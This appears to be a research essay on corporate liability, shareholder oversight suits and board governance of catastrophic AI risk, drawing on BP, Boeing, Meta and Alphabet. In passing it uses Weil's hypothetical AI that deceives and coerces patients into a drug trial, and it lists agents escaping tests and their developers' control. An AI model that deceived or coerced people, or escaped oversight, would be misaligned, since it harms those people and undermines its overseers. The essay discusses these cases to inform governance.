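Weil's example, in his post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. If training and deploying this system had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the company would owe punitive damages equal to a millionth of the harm of extinction, divided among the connected cases.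 At $10 million for each of eight billion lives, the total would be $80 billion. Few companies could pay that much, so the proposal might run into the problem it is meant to solve, which is that companies can't pay damages for the largest harms.

Weil divides the punitive damages among the victims with a formula:

one victim's share = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that the company could never pay for. CP is the victim's compensation, and CT is the total that all victims are expected to receive. EP measures how closely this kind of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all injuries. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent.

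Suppose N is $100 million and ten patients have each suffered $1 million of harm. Five fell ill because the system deceived them, a kind of injury with a link of 0.8, and five because of a routine dosing error, with a link of 0.2. The average link is 0.5, so each deceived patient receives $16 million in punitive damages and each of the others $4 million, for a total of $100 million.

The proposal depends on this link because, without it, a company could escape the punitive damages by preventing the small injuries while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. In the comments on another post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could lead companies to "eliminate warning shots" without making a catastrophe much less likely. He therefore wants the formula to give the link heavy weight. He also concedes that his system would work badly if developers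 expected few near misses, since there would be few cases in which to charge punitive damages.

Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. They normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt the idea. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that courts could easily find suitable smaller harms and calls the resulting signal to companies "very oblique and noisy". It argues that the government should insure developers against the largest risks and charge them according to how much risk they create.

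An oversight suit has nothing like Weil's formula, because it can recover only what the company lost. Suppose the Hugging Face break-in cost OpenAI $50 million. A shareholder could ask the directors to repay up to $50 million whether the break-in had a one-in-a-hundred chance of becoming a disaster or no chance at all. Directors who care only about such suits would therefore have no reason to fix problems that could lead to disaster before problems that would cost the company as much but couldn't lead to disaster.

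Judges consider how closely an earlier warning resembles a later harm, as the 2026 Boeing case shows. But that resemblance matters only once the later harm has happened, while the damages Weil proposes would be due after the near miss.

The two kinds of suit could reinforce each other. If a court ordered a company to pay Weil's punitive damages, a shareholder could try to recover the company's loss from the directors. Ramakrishnan mentions a more direct option, in which lawmakers would make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company hadn't hired independent experts to investigate its risks regularly. He doubts that changing liability would be enough without rules that apply before anyone gets hurt.

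### What falling injury rates hid at BP

Industrial safety offers a real test of whether work on small incidents prevents large ones. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel, which became known as the Baker Panel after its leader, former secretary of state James Baker.

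The report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety covers leaks, fires and explosions, and depends on factors such as equipment design, inspections and alarms.

Before the explosion, BP measured process safety mainly by injury rates. Those rates were improving, and BP mistakenly took this as a sign that its refineries were managing the risk of explosions well. The panel concluded that BP's reliance on these rates, together with a poor understanding of process safety, had created "a false sense of confidence".

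A committee of BP's board received yearly reports that covered process safety, but managers combined the figures as they passed them up the company, so reports to senior levels no longer showed how each refinery was doing. The panel found a "substantial gulf" between how well the safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked. It also worried that BP's safety audits mainly checked legal compliance. The committee, yearly reports and regular audits didn't give BP's directors an accurate picture, though such measures would probably be enough to defeat a reporting-system claim in Delaware.

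The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found evidence that attention to lesser incidents can displace attention to catastrophic risks. BP's managers tried to improve safety between 2002 and 2005 but worked mostly on slips, trips, falls and vehicle accidents, while process safety got worse. Maintenance spending rose in 2004, largely because BP had to comply with environmental rules and respond to accidents and outages.

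The agency blamed this on cost-cutting, pressure to produce and a failure to invest. Shareholder suits didn't cause it, so we can learn little from the case about how directors react to the threat of suits. But it is good evidence that a company can get better at preventing common injuries while the risk of an explosion grows.

Making process safety a legal duty hadn't solved the problem either. Federal rules required the refinery to study whether its pressure relief system was adequate, and by 2005 the study was 13 years overdue. This precedent suggests that SB 53 may not get boards to pay attention to catastrophic risk just by making it a compliance matter.

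But some of the refinery's smaller incidents were very good warnings because they involved the same equipment as the disaster, whereas a worker's fall showed almost nothing about whether that equipment was safe. The drum that overflowed in 2005 had released flammable vapor at least eight times before, and the refinery had investigated only three of those releases. If fear of lawsuits had made BP investigate them all, the company might have prevented the explosion.

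### Which AI incidents share controls with catastrophes?

The same distinction applies to AI. The table below sorts incidents by how much the controls against them would also help prevent a catastrophe. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Incident | What a board would improve | Related catastrophe | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape from a test | Isolation of tests, monitoring of agents, emergency shutdown | Agents cause mass harm outside their developer's control | High |
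| Thieves steal a model | Security around model weights | Criminals or a hostile state use the model in an attack | High |
| A chatbot contributes to a death | Self-harm detection, age checks, testing before release, reporting of dangerous users | A user gets help with a mass attack | Partial |
| Hackers steal users' conversations | Network security, storage of user data | Thieves steal a dangerous model | Partial |
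| A product fails after exaggerated claims | Accuracy tests, review of public statements | A company releases a dangerous model without proper tests | Low |
| A company misuses personal data | Consent, deletion of data | None directly | Very low |
| A company trains on pirated books | Licenses, records of training data | None directly | Very low |

Chatbot deaths are the hardest incidents to classify, because only some of the controls that might prevent them would also help prevent a catastrophe. Software that recognizes suicidal users won't recognize someone designing a virus, and age checks won't stop an adult terrorist. But more time for testing could help with all these dangers. Ramakrishnan notes that the Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted longer. OpenAI says it tested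 the model thoroughly. If a settlement led a board to let safety staff delay a release, that power would be just as useful if the next model turned out to be good at designing weapons.

A company's process for handling dangerous users is another control that applies to both lesser incidents and catastrophes. The system that should have warned police about the Tumbler Ridge account could also alert them to a user trying to make nerve gas.

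A lawyer who checks the licenses on training data has no reason to look for detailed papers on dangerous viruses. The review might still help a little, because someone looking for pirated books could also find those papers.

So far, shareholders have mostly sued over training data, where there is very little overlap. A board guided by the existing suits would work on the incidents in the bottom three rows of the table. This supports the displacement argument for now, though a successful suit over an agent break-in would give boards a reason to work on those in the top row.

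Reporting lines could help with every kind of incident. For example, a board could require managers to tell it whenever they overrule safety staff, whether the disagreement was about self-harm, stolen models or biological weapons. Oversight law is good at encouraging this kind of control, because the lack of any rule for telling the board was central to the cases against the directors of Blue Bell and Teligent. But BP's experience shows that a reporting line is much less useful if important details are lost before the report reaches the top.

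### Could fear of suits stop boards from looking?

In both displacement and spillover, a board looks harder at some risk. But a board that fears suits might prefer not to look for risks at all.

As Ramakrishnan argues, suits by injured people can discourage testing, much as fraud suits by investors can. If a company tests its model and finds a danger, victims can later use the results to show that the model caused their injuries and that the company knew about the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. But careful testing can also help a company, because it is evidence of reasonable care. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn more generally that companies may minimize their exposure to liability instead of the actual risk of harm.

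The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. If it lets anyone download the model and a hacker uses it in an attack, the victims may never be able to prove which model the hacker used. If the company runs the model on its own servers, its logs could provide the proof. The company may therefore have a legal reason to choose the release that is harder to control, although a jury might find that choice careless.

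Ramakrishnan thinks these incentives are especially worrying in AI because society depends on the developers to discover the risks. In other dangerous industries, regulators often require companies to test their products and report problems. SB 53 and the EU's rules now require some of this from AI developers, though a company could still write an SB 53 framework that omits the tests most likely to find problems.

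Large bills for lesser incidents could also make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that a company facing a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection" by taking big risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. An AI developer that owed billions over chatbot deaths might rush out a more powerful model, since it would have little left to lose.

Oversight suits depend even more on knowledge, because directors are liable only for bad faith. Shapira agrees that directors have strong reasons to stay ignorant of decisions that put profit above everything else. He says reporting-system claims exist mainly to combat this "willful blindness", since directors can be liable for never arranging to be told. Red-flags claims, in his account, target companies that keep breaking the law and compliance that looks good on paper but changes little. He says a third kind of claim, against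 directors who approve a plan to profit by evading regulations, discourages short-term thinking and harm to outsiders.

Directors therefore take a risk if they know nothing, but the law leaves them plenty of room to avoid learning about particular dangers. A board could receive regular reports on self-harm, privacy and security, and never ask whether its company's newest model could help someone make a virus. It would have a reporting system, and it would not have ignored any warning about viruses because it would not have received one. Something similar may have happened in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research which found that Japan's nuclear governance system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, even as companies followed formal compliance procedures.

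The main reply is that courts have protected boards that gather bad news. Reports to the board helped the directors of AmSouth, Marriott and, in 2026, Boeing win their cases, even though some reports described serious problems. Kierans and colleagues also cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that thorough records of risk management can reduce a company's exposure to liability and make insurance easier to get. On this evidence, good lawyers should tell directors to ask for bad news.

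That advice is sound if the directors are willing to act on what they learn, but less comforting when acting would be very expensive. The Regions directors' alleged knowledge of illegal fees became the basis of the case against them. An AI company's board might learn from a test that its best model can help make a biological weapon, and fixing the problem might delay the model for months while competitors released theirs. Directors who suspected that they would release the model anyway could be safer in court if nobody had run the test.

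Lawmakers could take away a board's choice to skip testing. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate and document their models' risks, and letting the records count as evidence that the company wasn't negligent. A board that skipped the test would then have broken a specific law, and oversight suits handle that kind of failure best.

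## What have boards changed after oversight suits?

Boards have mostly added committees, reporting lines and directors with relevant experience. Some of these changes could also cover other risks, but several address only the risk that led to the suit. There is little good evidence that any of them reduced violations or accidents.

The clearest examples come from settlements at four companies:

| Company | What the suit was about | Main changes | Do they reach other risks? |
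|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Bell | Food safety | None known | No |
| Boeing | The 737 MAX crashes | Directors with safety experience, a separate chair and chief executive, an ombudsperson | Partly |
| Meta | Users' privacy | Quarterly privacy reports to a board committee, new rules for directors and share sales | Mostly not |
| Alphabet | Antitrust | A new board committee, a company-wide compliance programme, a minimum budget | Yes, at least on paper |

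### Blue Bell's settlement came from another case

Blue Bell's $60 million settlement of 2020 resolved a suit related to *Marchand*, brought by investors in a limited partnership, though Irvin, Tucker and colleagues treat it as the end of *Marchand* itself. Allen Pusey of The Texas Lawbook reports that the company cancelled a $45.2 million loan to the partnership and agreed to pay $15 million to investors who had no part in running it. Neither term concerns how the board oversees food safety.

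*Marchand* itself went on for years. A board committee investigated the claims and in 2024 handed the case back to the estate of the original plaintiff, Jack Marchand (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*). In December 2025 a judge ruled that the $60 million deal did not affect the case, partly because Blue Bell had waited more than five years to argue that it did (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025)).

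The trial, which ended in late March 2026, was the first oversight trial to run its full course, because Meta's had stopped on the second day. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would probably win, although their testimony raised doubts about how the company reported red flags. By then almost eleven years had passed since the recall, so the case can hardly have put quick pressure on the board to change.

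### Boeing's board learned more, but the violations continued

Boeing's 2021 settlement changed who could sit on its board and how some employees could report problems. The company's insurers paid it $237.5 million on the directors' behalf, according to ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 MAX Settlement*. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. At least three directors must have safety-related experience, Carrier Management reports, and the bylaws must require different people to serve as chief executive and chair.

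Boeing promised to run an ombudsperson programme for at least five years. It was for employees who do certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which lets Boeing's own staff carry out some of its checks. According to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, the ombudsperson reports to Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, not directly to the board.

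The rules about directors could help with any kind of danger, because an engineer on the board can ask about both bolts and software. The ombudsperson's role was more relevant to the software problem behind the two crashes than to the missing bolts of January 2024. A factory mechanic who noticed the bolts were missing might not have thought the ombudsperson was meant for him.

By 2024 Boeing's directors knew far more about safety than they had in 2018, but the manufacturing violations they read about continued. More monitoring didn't make the factory safe by itself, though it helped the directors defeat the second suit.

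Some of these reforms can also expire. Boeing agreed to its settlement in November 2021, so it may soon be free to end the ombudsperson programme. The drug maker Sepracor had to keep the reforms from its 2007 settlement, including new rules on stock options, for only four years, according to a table of past settlements that BLB&G (2026) filed in a Massachusetts court.

### Meta's reports cover privacy

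Meta's settlement is the narrowest of the three that brought reforms. The list attached to the agreement, Meta's *Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025), contains four changes:

- Meta's existing whistleblower programme will refer more explicitly to privacy violations, and a board committee will receive a summary each quarter of the privacy issues that whistleblowers raise through the company's hotline.
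- Directors will have their own code of conduct.
- Mark Zuckerberg will lose his authority to decide whether a director has a conflict of interest.
- The chief legal officer, or someone the officer chooses, must approve executives' prearranged plans to sell shares.

The list names no outside monitor and no end date.

Suppose one employee calls the hotline to report that an app is collecting children's data without consent, and another calls to report that a team skipped a test of whether a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the settlement, only the first report has to appear in the next quarterly summary to the board committee. Meta may well have another rule that would bring the second report to the board, but the shareholders' suit didn't create one.

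Even the privacy reports could be less useful than they sound. A summary can leave out the details that show how serious a problem is, as the yearly safety reports to BP's board did.

It is also hard to credit the suit with much of Meta's privacy work. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025) shows that the first shareholder sued in April 2018 and the two sides agreed to settle in July 2025. By then, a twenty-year FTC order had been imposing obligations on Meta's business for six years.

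### Alphabet's new committee

Alphabet's reforms are the broadest. Two pension funds sued its leaders in December 2021, alleging that they had let Google break antitrust law in search, advertising and its app store. A judge paused the case from April 2022 until the settlement in 2025, according to the *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The shareholders therefore won changes without a ruling on whether their claims were strong enough to proceed, which is encouraging for the plaintiffs in the untested AI copyright suits.

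Alphabet agreed to create a Risk and Compliance Committee of its board, supported by two committees of executives. It also agreed to maintain RegReady, a programme that centralizes compliance work and places compliance staff with product teams to find legal problems before a launch. It must spend at least $500 million on compliance within ten years. It must also keep employees' chat messages for longer than the usual 24 hours when the messages may be evidence in a lawsuit, which could help future plaintiffs. The court kept the power to enforce these terms after its final judgment in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025)).

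Alphabet spent $11 million on regulatory readiness (RegReady) in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. Its new commitment of $500 million over ten years averages $50 million a year, so it could meet the commitment while spending less each year than it did in 2024. *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), filed by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Scott+Scott, calls the deal historic and says $500 million is nearly four times what Alphabet spent on regulatory readiness over the previous three years, but that compares ten years of spending with three.

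Before approving Alphabet's deal, Judge Rita Lin suggested that the company would probably have spent well over $500 million on compliance anyway, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). She said that if she had been giving her son a $20 allowance for ten years, he wouldn't much value a promise of at least $15. Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, agreed with her summary but expected the company to spend the money in much less than ten years. It had nearly met an earlier ten-year commitment of $310 million in five years.

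Lin also doubted that the suit had caused the changes Alphabet made in 2021 and 2022, because government investigations seemed a more likely reason. Feldman said he didn't know whether Alphabet would have made those changes without the suit, but he said the board committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit".

Feldman had a reason to say so, since both sides needed to convince Lin that the settlement was worth something. The plaintiffs' lawyers also wanted a fee, and Lin was reluctant to give them $80 million for a case that relied heavily on evidence from other people's lawsuits. But Feldman's account of the committee is plausible. Both sides described the committee as the hardest part of the negotiations, and Patrick Coughlin, who represented the shareholders, said they had argued about it for a year and a half.

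In a letter in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), however, the chair tells shareholders that the committee reflects the board's "commitment to robust oversight".

The hearing also raised two ways suits might discourage reform. Feldman warned that if plaintiffs' lawyers got no credit for changes a company made during a case, they would ask the next company to delay its changes until it settled. Coughlin thought other technology companies might have avoided creating such a committee because it could make directors responsible for receiving reports. The same fear of knowing too much could stop an AI company's board from asking about dangerous tests.

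Coughlin's main argument for the new committee was that Alphabet's audit committee focused mostly on the accounts. The new committee has its own agenda, but the same three directors sit on both. The audit committee met thirteen times in 2025. The new one, created in late October, met once that year, though its charter requires at least four meetings a year. The change guarantees some time for legal risks but adds to the same directors' workload.

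### Have the changes prevented anything?

These settlements record what companies promised to do, so nobody can tell from them whether the changes prevented accidents. It is much easier to check that a committee met than to show that it prevented an accident.

Regulators were also pressing all four companies to change. If Meta breaks fewer privacy rules in the next few years, the FTC's order will be at least as likely a cause as a quarterly summary of hotline reports. Shareholders usually sue after a company's worst year, so its record would often improve afterwards even if the board changed nothing.

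Counting violations can also mislead, because a company that monitors itself better finds more of them. Suppose a company commits 100 violations a year and detects 20. After a suit, it cuts the number to 80 and detects half of them. Its records now show 40 violations, twice as many as before, even though the true number has fallen by a fifth.

Serious accidents are easier to count, but they are too rare to show whether board reforms work. Boeing's 2024 accident shows that the company's reforms didn't prevent every dangerous failure. They may have prevented others, but we don't know what would have happened without them.

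The effect of a ruling such as *Marchand* would be just as hard to measure, because it applied to every Delaware company from the same day. Researchers could compare those companies with ones incorporated elsewhere, but courts in other states often follow Delaware. It might be better to compare companies that depend on one heavily regulated product, as Blue Bell did, with companies that have many products. If *Marchand* changed behaviour, the first group should have added more safety committees and, eventually, had fewer serious violations. But more committees would show only that boards had reorganized.

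### What do AI companies' boards watch?

Alphabet's new committee could oversee catastrophic AI risk if the directors wanted it to. Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter covers the company's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and its compliance with laws worldwide. The charter doesn't mention AI, but it also doesn't limit the committee to antitrust, the risk that shareholders sued over. The committee's job would include overseeing compliance with SB 53 or the EU's rules on dangerous models. Feldman told Lin that, within two years, most of the $500 million might go to "AI regulation in Europe".

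Alphabet's settlement is the best evidence for spillover among the four. The suit was about antitrust, but it left Alphabet with a committee, a budget and compliance staff that the company could also use to obey AI safety laws. These resources are for compliance, though, which covers only part of catastrophic risk.

The charter also says that the committee isn't responsible for risks that the full board or another committee oversees directly. Alphabet says its full board has ultimate oversight of AI strategy and risk, and that the new committee helps with AI risks "as needed". So it is unclear who would have to ask if Google had tested whether its latest Gemini model could help with biological weapons. The board says it discusses AI strategy regularly and extensively, but those discussions could easily be about products and data centres rather than risks.

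SHARE (2026), a Canadian investor group, joined two other investors in asking Alphabet to give its audit committee formal responsibility for AI. They complained that the board had removed civil and human rights from a committee's duties in October 2025, the month it created the new committee. Alphabet opposed the proposal and argued that broad charters let its committees adapt as risks change. The proposal won about 4 percent of the vote in June 2026. It had almost no chance of passing without Page and Brin, who control about half the votes, but 4 percent is low even allowing for their share.

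In support of the proposal, which was about human rights, SHARE cited a $68 million settlement over private conversations that Google Assistant had allegedly recorded, and settlements over chatbots that had allegedly harmed children. Other shareholder proposals at the same meeting dealt with false information from AI, the data used to train it and the water used in developing it. None of the ten proposals focused on mass-casualty attacks or on losing control of AI agents. Even the shareholders who pushed hardest for AI oversight were mostly worried about harms that had already led to lawsuits or public controversy, which is consistent with the displacement argument.

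Other companies seem to have given their boards AI duties without an oversight suit forcing them to. SHARE wrote in May 2026 that Microsoft and Meta had already assigned AI oversight to board committees. Microsoft must have done so before Eric Anderson filed his copyright suit at the end of June. Meta's privacy settlement doesn't mention AI.

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee before families sued over users' deaths, and no known oversight suit led to its creation. The committee has overseen the response to at least one precursor incident, the Hugging Face break-in. This weakens the argument that boards will watch AI only if shareholders sue them, though pressure from regulators, employees and the public may have contributed.

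We can't tell much from these duties without knowing what information the directors ask for. A committee responsible for "AI risk" could spend a year on copyright and privacy. A more useful charter would require managers to report the results of dangerous-capability tests before each release, every case of agents escaping their controls, and every decision to overrule the safety staff.

Alphabet's charter has a modest version of this. It lets managers responsible for risk and compliance speak to the committee personally at any time, so they wouldn't have to take a concern through the chief executive. But, as at Blue Bell, the charter doesn't require them to bring the board any particular warning.
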